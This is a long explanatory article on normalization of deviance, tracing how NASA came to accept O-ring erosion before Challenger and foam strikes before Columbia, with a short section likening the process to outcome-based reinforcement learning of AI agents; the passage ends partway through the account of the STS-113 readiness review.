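# Normalization of deviance: how repeated success without failure makes rising risk acceptable

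## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard because the departure has not yet led to disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from NASA's records in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003, killing another seven astronauts. Safety specialists have since applied the term in aviation, medicine and computer security, usually to describe a workplace where people skip a precaution so often that they no longer notice.

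Both accidents followed years of recurring damage. Hot gas had been burning the rubber O-rings in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets since 1981, and insulating foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and striking the vehicle for years before a piece of it broke Columbia's wing. Engineers analysed the damage, wrote it up and discussed it in formal reviews before launch, then recommended flying again. Vaughan writes in *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two disasters, that everyone at the agency knew about both problems and their histories. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board began its *Report Volume I* (2003) by asking why NASA kept flying with a known fault and why managers, at the end, set aside their engineers' concerns. The inquiry into Challenger had started with almost the same two questions 17 years earlier.

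### A standard that moves

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) uses "normalized" to mean that engineers and managers took information they had first seen as a signal of danger and, in their official decisions, reinterpreted it as "acceptable and non-deviant". In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) adds that engineers and managers together built up a view of the situation that let them continue as usual while signs of trouble kept appearing.

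Normalization of deviance requires a standard, a departure from it, and a later standard wide enough to include the departure. For the space shuttle, the original standard was the design. It allowed no hot gas to damage the O-rings and no foam to strike the vehicle, so any case of either was a violation, the term used by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The departure was the damage that engineers found after flights. After the first incident of each kind, they concluded that the design could tolerate it, and from then on they treated similar damage as predicted behavior. The board likened the growing record of survived damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger departures. This widening of the standard distinguishes normalization from a simple lapse, such as when a crew knowingly skips a check once but still accepts the standard that requires it.

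Suppose an organization tolerates no damage at first, then accepts damage of size 1 because the flight survived. If it compares each new case with the worst one it has already accepted, damage of size 2 is only 1 over the limit, and once that is accepted, so is damage of size 3. After five rounds the limit is 5, although no one ever approved a jump from 0 to 5. NASA's process was less mechanical than this. Its engineers ran tests and calculations before they accepted anything, and many flights came back without such damage. But Vaughan found that engineers measured each new anomaly against those they had already accepted, and the board observed that each decision, taken by itself, had seemed correct.

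Vaughan traces the acceptance to three causes that worked together. First, the engineers responsible for a part came to share a belief that it was safe, and each safe return strengthened that belief. Second, production pressure, meaning pressure from schedule, budget or competition, discouraged NASA from stopping flights over a fault that did not look fatal. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would fly often enough to cover much of its own cost. Third, the division of labor and reporting lines kept people from seeing the whole danger even when no one was hiding it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. For example, senior reviewers at NASA could challenge only the analysis that the working engineers gave them.

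The word "deviance" can mislead. In Vaughan's account, the hardware deviated, while the people at NASA followed the agency's procedures for accepting risk, which helped convince them that flying was safe. Later usage is looser. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) cites a definition from Vaughan in which people grow so used to a deviant behaviour that they stop seeing it as deviant. His example is a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures and checklists. In that case, the standard that weakened was the procedure itself, but the same three parts are present.

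Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia board's chapter on the parallels with Challenger, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* is better evidence on the central point because it appeared in 1986, a decade before her book. It found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, reacted to damaged seals by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

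### What the term does not cover

Most people first blame a disaster of this kind on somebody who put money or ambition ahead of lives, but such people may be less common than the stereotype suggests. Scholars of corporate crime call them "amoral calculators", managers who know that an act is illegal or harmful, weigh the likely penalty against the gain, and go ahead. Vaughan cites a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment, in which executives said they had known that the collusion was illegal and did harm. But Vaughan also cites a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

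In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls going to the National Archives in Washington, which held the documents from the Challenger inquiry, expecting to find that people had knowingly broken rules. She came away convinced that the acts the Rogers Commission had treated as violations conformed to NASA's rules, and that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. The commission's record doesn't fully support her view, because nobody entered the first in-flight O-ring erosion into the problem-tracking system that held other flight anomalies. The distinction between knowing violation and normalization still holds, even if some individuals behaved worse than she allows. Unlike people who knowingly break a rule, those who have normalized a deviation no longer think they are breaking one, so the threat of punishment has little effect on them.

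People can also rely on a dangerous machine because they do not know that it is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the joint in the space shuttle's booster would close under the pressure of ignition. In a 1977 test, they used water to pressurize a casing to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened. Anyone who trusted the joint before that test was mistaken about how it behaved but had not relaxed a safety standard. Normalization can begin only after people have received a warning, so more information does not automatically correct it.

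Some rules are too strict, or strict in the wrong place, and a well-run organization will sometimes relax one. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) describes how American air traffic controllers adapt uniform national procedures to their own facilities because the airspace differs from place to place. She credits this kind of improvisation with helping to keep the system safe. It is hard to tell a justified change from a normalized violation at the time. The booster engineers also had an argument for tolerating some damage, because a second O-ring stood behind the first.

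It helps to ask where the reason for the change came from. Before any aircraft flew under the adapted rule, the controllers could explain why the original did not suit their airspace. If the main argument for departing from a rule is that nothing went wrong last time, it may rest on luck. NASA's engineers had more than that argument, but according to the Columbia board, their analysis of both faults was incomplete because they understood what was happening without ever understanding why.

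The term is easy to confuse with "normal accidents," the title and subject of a 1984 book by Charles Perrow, another American sociologist. In Vaughan's summary, Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling in high-risk technologies make some accidents unavoidable. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several failures interacted unexpectedly, inspired the book. Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable. Such an accident could happen in the first week of operation, without any standard slipping beforehand. Normalization of deviance takes time and produces warnings along the way, and Vaughan points out that this long buildup gives people more opportunity to intervene.

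### Near misses and outcome bias

Many of those warnings are near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) gives the everyday example of a driver who checks messages at the wheel. Nothing happens, the driver does it again, and after a while the habit feels safe. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres during a five-second look at a phone. Whether a child steps out in that distance does not depend on the driver's judgement, but it will determine how everyone, including the driver, describes that judgement afterwards.

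Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding knew and could reasonably expect. Results are still evidence, and a long record of them should count. The error is to treat one harmless result as conclusive when it is only weak evidence that the decision was sound. NASA's engineers reasoned this way about the largest foam strike before Columbia's last flight. They accepted that the piece was big and had done damage, but were reassured because there were no serious consequences.

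After a disaster, the same bias makes decisions look reckless even if they seemed routine to the people making them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board answered that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows they may be about to die and NASA's staff did not see their launches that way. The board's answer fairly describes what the staff believed, but it does not show that the belief was reasonable. The concept also calls for some caution, because Vaughan built it from a disaster, and researchers would rarely study an organization as closely if it had widened a standard but never had an accident.

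### How outcome-based training works

One of the main methods for training AI agents is also based on results. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing text. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more or less likely according to a numerical reward. In outcome-based training, the reward depends on the graded result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it.

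Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The agent makes an attempt, which is one complete try from start to finish. A grader, often another program, checks the end state, for instance by running a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they do not. The training program collects several attempts at the same task and subtracts a baseline, such as the group's average reward, from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model that govern its output, so that steps from the two passing attempts become somewhat more probable in similar situations and steps from the six failing ones somewhat less. Over many tasks, these small adjustments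 shape how the agent works.

In the simplest version, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt contained a careful check, a pointless detour and a risky command, the update makes all three more likely. Over many attempts, the updates to the detour tend to cancel out, because it appears in failures about as often as in successes. Developers can also grade individual steps or penalize particular actions. But if they grade only the end result, the reward doesn't reflect how close an attempt came to doing harm. NASA's engineers could at least examine the scorched O-rings. They also held beliefs about risk, whereas training can change what an agent does even if the agent has no beliefs about risk.

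The shuttle and the training program are both examples of a process that responds only to results. Results alone don't show whether a success was safe or lucky, so the process reinforces whatever came before it, whether that was a sound method or a risk that happened to work out.

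## How O-ring damage came to be accepted before Challenger

At NASA, the process ran for about nine years, from the first pressure test of the booster joint in 1977 to the loss of Challenger in January 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes it as a five-step cycle. A signal of danger appears, NASA officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, NASA officially accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies. The next time damage appears, engineers start from the risk already accepted. The memos, problem reports and briefing charts that the Rogers Commission collected document the cycle almost flight by flight.

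### The joint and its two seals

Each booster held its fuel in four steel cases stacked end to end. The cases met at field joints, where a tongue on the rim of one case fitted into a U-shaped slot on the other, and two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to close the gap. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint between the case and the nozzle. Putty filled the space between the burning fuel and the rings. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring tightly into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary O-ring would seal in the same way.

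Thiokol had based the joint on the one in the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. Titan's joint had only one O-ring, but the insulation of neighboring cases fitted tightly together and helped keep gas away from it. In the shuttle's joint, only putty kept gas away from the rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them. Under NASA's program requirements of June 1977, most flight systems also had to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. The joint therefore needed a working secondary ring.

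The first sign of danger came before any shuttle had flown. In a 1977 pressure test, the booster joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm) at the primary O-ring, a movement engineers called joint rotation. As the joint opens, the O-rings lose the compression they need to seal. Thiokol reported the result to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, but Thiokol's engineers did not expect serious trouble and scheduled no further tests to settle the question.

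Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design of the booster joint. In October 1977, Leon Ray wrote that leaving it unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new design. In January 1979, his branch chief, John Miller, signed a memo drafted by Ray warning that the secondary O-ring could come away from the metal completely. The commission that later investigated the Challenger accident found no reply. In 1980, a NASA committee asked for more full-scale tests, and the booster program answered that its completed and planned tests were enough. The committee declared the motor's certification satisfactory that September, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981.

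### From the first erosion to a waiver

After the second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring in one of the field joints to a depth of 0.053 inches. This remained the deepest erosion in any field joint until Challenger's last flight. Before each launch, NASA held a series of flight readiness reviews, which began with the contractors, moved up through Marshall and the shuttle program office in Houston, and ended at headquarters. None of the reviews for the third flight covered the erosion. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing it, but NASA flew again without officially acknowledging or accepting the risk.

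In 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted Ray's argument of five years that the joint could open too far for the secondary ring to work as a backup once the pressure in the motor passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. In December, they changed the joint's official rating from Criticality 1R, for a part with a backup, to Criticality 1, for a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

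The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so NASA needed a waiver, a formal decision to proceed anyway. Headquarters approved one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two officials connected with the program told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied that it was tied to the flight and said that people in the program had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had."

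The written case for the waiver cited Titan's record and the results of ground tests. Many managers also still believed that the secondary ring would work in almost every case. They reasoned that the joint takes time to open, so the secondary ring was still in position to catch a leak for roughly the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle program, testified that he had expected two working seals unless the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Managers continued to cite the secondary ring as a backup in readiness reviews for years after NASA changed the rating.

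### How the limit moved

Erosion returned in February 1984 on flight 41-B, in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report and presented the damage at the next readiness reviews. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could erode at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Marshall concluded in its problem record that the damage required no remedy and should not delay future launches.

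Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring. NASA had used a comparison with Titan to support the waiver. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, pointed out that Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but warned that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

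NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints but classed it as outside the readiness process, so the next shuttle could fly without waiting for it. Thiokol was due to finish the review by the end of May 1984 but did not give its final answer until August 1985, after nine more flights.

The wording changed as the damage continued. The table draws on the Presidential Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Rogers report.

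| Flight | Deepest O-ring erosion | Treatment in later readiness reviews |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 in, field joint | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 in, field joint | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 0.034 in, nozzle joint | Discussed at a lower level, not at headquarters |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046 in, nozzle joint | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 in, field joint | "Acceptable risk" |
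| 51-D, April 1985 | 0.068 in, nozzle joint | No mention found |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 in, nozzle joint | "Closed" |
| 51-G, June 1985 | 0.023 in, nozzle joint | No mention found |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 in, nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 0.075 in, nozzle joint | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 in, nozzle joint | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

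The deepest field-joint erosion before Challenger was the first, so the damage did not worsen steadily. But NASA accepted more kinds of damage over time. It first accepted a scorched primary ring, then gas leaking past that ring and heat reaching the secondary, and finally erosion of the secondary. Each bad result also added to the experience base that reviewers used to judge later damage. Before 51-B flew, erosion of 0.075 inches would have been the deepest on record. When that much was found after 61-A, six months after 51-B, it was less than half the record, and reviewers treated it as familiar.

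One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more frequent. Before launch, technicians pressurized the space between the two O-rings to make sure they sealed. Putty could hold the pressure and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, which later let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the test pressure rose, the share of flights with damaged nozzle-joint seals went from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but judged it more important to confirm that the rings could seal.

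### The cold launch and the burned-through ring

Flight 51-C, the coldest launch so far, lifted off on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal" around almost a third of one joint. This worried him more than earlier erosion because gas flowing around a ring that has not yet sealed removes rubber much faster than a jet striking one that has.

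Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, sent an urgent message asking for a summary of every case of erosion and the reasons for accepting it. In its briefing, Thiokol named low temperature as a factor for the first time and warned that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." Marshall cut the analysis from 18 pages to one and dropped the reference to temperature before it reached headquarters on February 21. The remaining page referred back to the review for 41-C and cited "limited exposure and redundancy" as grounds for accepting the risk, although NASA had officially ruled out that redundancy more than two years earlier.

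Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

A more serious warning came from 51-B, which flew in April 1985. When Thiokol took apart its left nozzle joint in June, the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded but held. Mulloy later told the commission that this was a new event "that we certainly did not understand." Within about a week, however, Marshall and Thiokol concluded that the putty had masked a ring that could not seal, because the leak check was done at only 100 pounds per square inch, and that the higher-pressure test would prevent a repeat. On July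 2, Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed.

That month, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under its rules, this blocked launches until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's, so in practice it prompted reviews of the damage but did not stop launches. He explained that it obliged reviewers to consider the latest damage and check that it was "within our experience base."

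Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the one for the field joint. He replied that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak check. His answer addressed only one way a ring could fail to seal. Thiokol's own tests had just shown that cold could also slow an undamaged ring.

In December 1985, with no new joint ready, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem and, when the commission asked why, answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error. Because of it, the launch constraint did not come up as an open item before Challenger's flight.

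### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah alerted Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, who passed their concerns to Marshall's resident manager there. Marshall's staff set up a teleconference, in which Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Boisjoly explained that rubber hardens in the cold, and compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, gas might leak past it until the joint had opened too far for the secondary ring to stop the gas.

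Someone on the call objected that flight 61-A had leaked soot at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the effect of cold. The engineers' charts also left out the undamaged flights, which would have made the link between cold and O-ring damage much clearer.

Even the engineers based their minimum launch temperature on flight experience, setting it at the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had also had the worst leakage past the rings. Mulloy complained that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. According to Rogers Commission testimony, McDonald appealed to an older standard, as he understood that the motor was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F.

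Mulloy replied that those figures referred to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading "asinine," because so much propellant would hardly cool even in extreme cold. Mulloy's reading had some basis, since the 1980 committee had stated its recommended test range in terms of propellant temperature. But under that reading, the O-rings had no minimum temperature.

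George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs. Then Jerry Mason, the senior vice president in the room, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers decided to recommend launching and faxed NASA a signed statement.

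Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues tried to prove the opposite, but, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Vaughan's whole cycle took place within a few hours that evening, with the forecast as the signal, the call as the acknowledgment, the charts and private discussion as the review, and the fax as the acceptance. Challenger launched the next morning, and the Rogers Commission concluded that the seals in a field joint of the right booster failed.

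### Feynman on the safety factor

Thiokol's managers gave two main reasons for their decision: the secondary ring would be in position to seal, and the primary ring could erode three times as deeply as in the previous worst case and still work. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, objected to officials calling this a safety factor of three. A safety factor is spare strength that a designer adds to cover unexpected loads or weak material. If a bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under the load it was built for, Feynman argued, it has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the design had failed.

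The size of the supposed safety margin also depended on which damage officials chose for comparison. Thiokol had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it. That is about three times the 0.038 inches of erosion found after 51-C, but only 2.4 times the 0.053 inches found after STS-2. In the 1984 reviews, officials had compared a possible 0.090 inches with a test at 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5 percent. None of these comparisons used the original standard, which allowed no damage.

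Feynman also distrusted the erosion estimates. Engineers had calculated how much rubber would burn away by fitting a curve to data from a similar material, without fully understanding the process. Some data points were twice the value the curve gave. If the estimate of 0.090 inches were wrong by the same factor, the true figure would be 0.180 inches, well beyond the deepest cut that Thiokol had shown to be safe. The estimate also assumed that the ring had already sealed, which nobody could rely on because gas had leaked past rings on several flights.

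### Why the cycle continued

Vaughan names three causes, and the record shows all of them: shared belief, production pressure and structural secrecy. The belief took hold in a work group of engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who worked on the joint. Vaughan notes that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was experimental, and that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so a scorched O-ring did not stand out.

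The evidence was also mixed, since two flights after the leak on 41-D came back with undamaged rings. According to Columbia Magazine, the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Even Boisjoly shared the group's reasoning, testifying that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had."

Production pressure began long before the eve of the Challenger launch. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid promised the lowest costs, and the officials who chose it thought the technical weaknesses identified in its proposal would be easy to correct. By the time Thiokol set up a task force to fix the seals in August 1985, shuttles were flying every month or two. Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motor, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight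 to ten engineers were really committed to the work.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. Commercial pressure could also have favored caution, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that Thiokol might lose the contract if it failed to fix the joint.

Structural secrecy is clearest in the case of Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston, one level above Marshall's project managers. He did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. Marshall no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not send his office the reports that would have tracked it across flights. He might have learned of the problem when Marshall ordered new motor cases for joint tests, but headquarters funded them directly.

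Shortly before midnight on January 27, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the long argument about the O-rings that had just ended, because he thought it was settled and was a matter to be handled at his own level. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring "the secret seal." Vaughan's later statement that everyone at the agency knew about the problem therefore goes too far.

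### Whether managers knowingly gambled

Others have blamed the managers more directly. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. These accusations differ because a manager who should have known may have sincerely misread the evidence.

Documents written before the accident strongly support Vaughan's view that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Marshall and Thiokol discussed the erosion in review after review and wrote down their reasons for accepting it. In January 1985 Mulloy demanded a history of every damaged seal, which a manager trying to conceal a gamble is unlikely to have done.

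The engineers' protests are the best evidence that people understood the danger. As early as 1978, Miller had warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure." In a memo of July 31, 1985, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly told Lund that people could die if the failure that burned a ring on 51-B happened in a field joint. He wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly "without fear of failure" while tests led gradually to a solution, and that the burned ring had changed this position. His description of the earlier position, written six months before the disaster, is close to Vaughan's account. He asked for a team to fix the joint but did not ask for flights to stop.

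Ebeling went further and came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors, but he admitted that he had not told "the right people." The commission's history of the joint mentions no formal recommendation by Thiokol against launching until January 27, 1986, and that recommendation applied only to cold weather. Some engineers plainly understood that the joint could kill a crew, but most of them still accepted flying under conditions they considered normal.

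According to Astronomy magazine, social scientists before Vaughan's book mostly explained the decision to launch as groupthink, in which group members put harmony ahead of critical judgment. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the prelaunch teleconference, in which engineers and managers argued openly for about two hours. It better fits the end of the call, when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation and nobody spoke. But groupthink on one evening cannot explain why NASA had been accepting O-ring damage for years.

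Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to defend. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office in Houston, and it did not. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring concerns through the readiness reviews, but the commission found that the reviews for Challenger's flight had not mentioned them. These were serious failures to report, though they do not show that anyone expected the shuttle to be lost. The documents are stronger evidence that managers should have recognized the danger than that they did. Marshall's own files recorded Ray's measurements, the 1982 change of rating and the burned ring from 51-B.

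Feynman found a similar decline in standards for the shuttle's main engines, which a different contractor, Rocketdyne, had built. NASA had originally adopted an aviation rule that counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed.

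## How foam strikes came to be accepted before Columbia

Foam had been striking the shuttle since its first flight in April 1981, so NASA grew used to foam damage during the same years as O-ring damage. In 1986, Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle program, cited foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well his program managed risk. He recalled that pieces of foam insulation up to a foot long had broken off four or five fuel tanks and damaged one orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. His staff had put a camera on the next flight, confirmed that the foam was to blame and discussed how much damage would be acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted his testimony in 2003, after foam had destroyed Columbia.

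### The tank, the heat shield and the debris rule

The external tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without foam insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and thick ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off at launch. Machines sprayed on most of the foam, an inch or two thick, but workers shaped thicker pieces by hand over some fittings. Two of these pieces were the ramps at the bipod, a V-shaped strut that held the front of the orbiter to the tank.

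Any foam that came loose could hit the orbiter's heat shield. Tiles covered the underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, covered the front edges of the wings. Some parts of the shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. NASA's specifications therefore allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that normally wore away as the tank heated. They required the heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot.

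According to the board, NASA did not meet its debris requirements on any mission. After the first flight, technicians had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known how much debris to expect.

### From safety problem to repair job

NASA had usable pictures from 79 of the shuttle's 113 flights, and they showed foam loss on 65 of those flights, or 82 percent. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp. The board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. The right ramp had lost none on the 66 flights where pictures showed it clearly.

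The first known loss of ramp foam was on STS-7 in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece came off. NASA recorded it as an in-flight anomaly, a category that required engineers to resolve the problem before the next launch or show that it was not dangerous. NASA closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the tiles, and the closing documents did not mention any fix to the foam. Once NASA accepted tile repair as a solution, it judged each new strike by how long the repairs would take. The table traces NASA's response, drawing on the board's history of debris damage.

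| Flight | What happened | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | First known ramp loss | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Foam loss extending into the left ramp | Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten areas of foam missing | Anomaly, "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece lost from the ramp area | Anomalies, closed by one office as an "accepted flight risk" |
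| STS-56, April 1993 | Large area of tile damage | Anomaly, "in-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them over an inch | "Out-of-family," closed after ten more flights |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece lost from the ramp | No anomaly, only an "action" |

NASA missed two more ramp losses, on STS-52 in 1992 and STS-62 in 1994, until the board asked it to search its old pictures.

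NASA defined an in-family problem as one that engineers had seen before, analyzed and understood. It defined an accepted risk as a threat that they understood but could not eliminate, and whose cause was unlikely to recur. Foam loss fitted neither definition, because it happened on most flights and NASA still did not fully understand it in 2003, according to the board's findings as compiled by Spaceflight Now. After STS-50, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk, thereby acknowledging that foam was dangerous, while another said that it was not a safety issue.

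NASA also had evidence that debris could do serious harm. In December 1988, debris hit Atlantis on STS-27R, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate, and the mission's commander later told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. The debris had most likely come from the nose of a booster, so NASA changed the booster's insulation and closed the problem. Its staff could still say, correctly, that foam had never endangered an orbiter. In 1992, Atlantis came back from STS-45 with two gouges in a carbon panel on its right wing. NASA did not determine what had hit the panel but thought it was probably orbital debris.

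STS-87 prompted a more serious effort. NASA had changed the gas used to make some of the foam, and the new foam shed earlier in the launch than usual. Engineers thinned and vented it over nine flights, and after the tenth NASA decided the losses had fallen to an "acceptable level." The board noted that this was the amount of shedding NASA had seen before. NASA now considered the problem fixed when damage returned to its usual level, even though the design requirement was still no foam shedding.

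### How NASA cleared the next flight after STS-112

On October 7, 2002, a piece of the left bipod ramp broke off 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112. It hit a booster and left a dent 3 inches deep in its insulation. It was the first ramp loss NASA had noticed in ten years.

The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss it had detected. Managers at a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, who now ran the shuttle program, decided against it. They instead assigned the tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy by December 5, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for November 10. The deadline then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's flight in January, so NASA would fly two missions before the project had to explain the loss.

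An anomaly could have delayed STS-113, which had to bring home a space station crew before their 180-day limit in orbit. NASA had also promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 by February 19, 2004. That required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many of their staff said there was. The board agreed with the staff, but concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" the foam decision.

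NASA discussed foam loss openly at the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31, where CBS News reported that it was the tank specialists' only "special topic". Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, told the review that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage to an orbiter in 112 flights. He also claimed in his slides that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced workers had made it, and that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. The design had in fact changed. His other claims may have been true, but as the board pointed out, they gave no reason to expect less foam loss or less damage.

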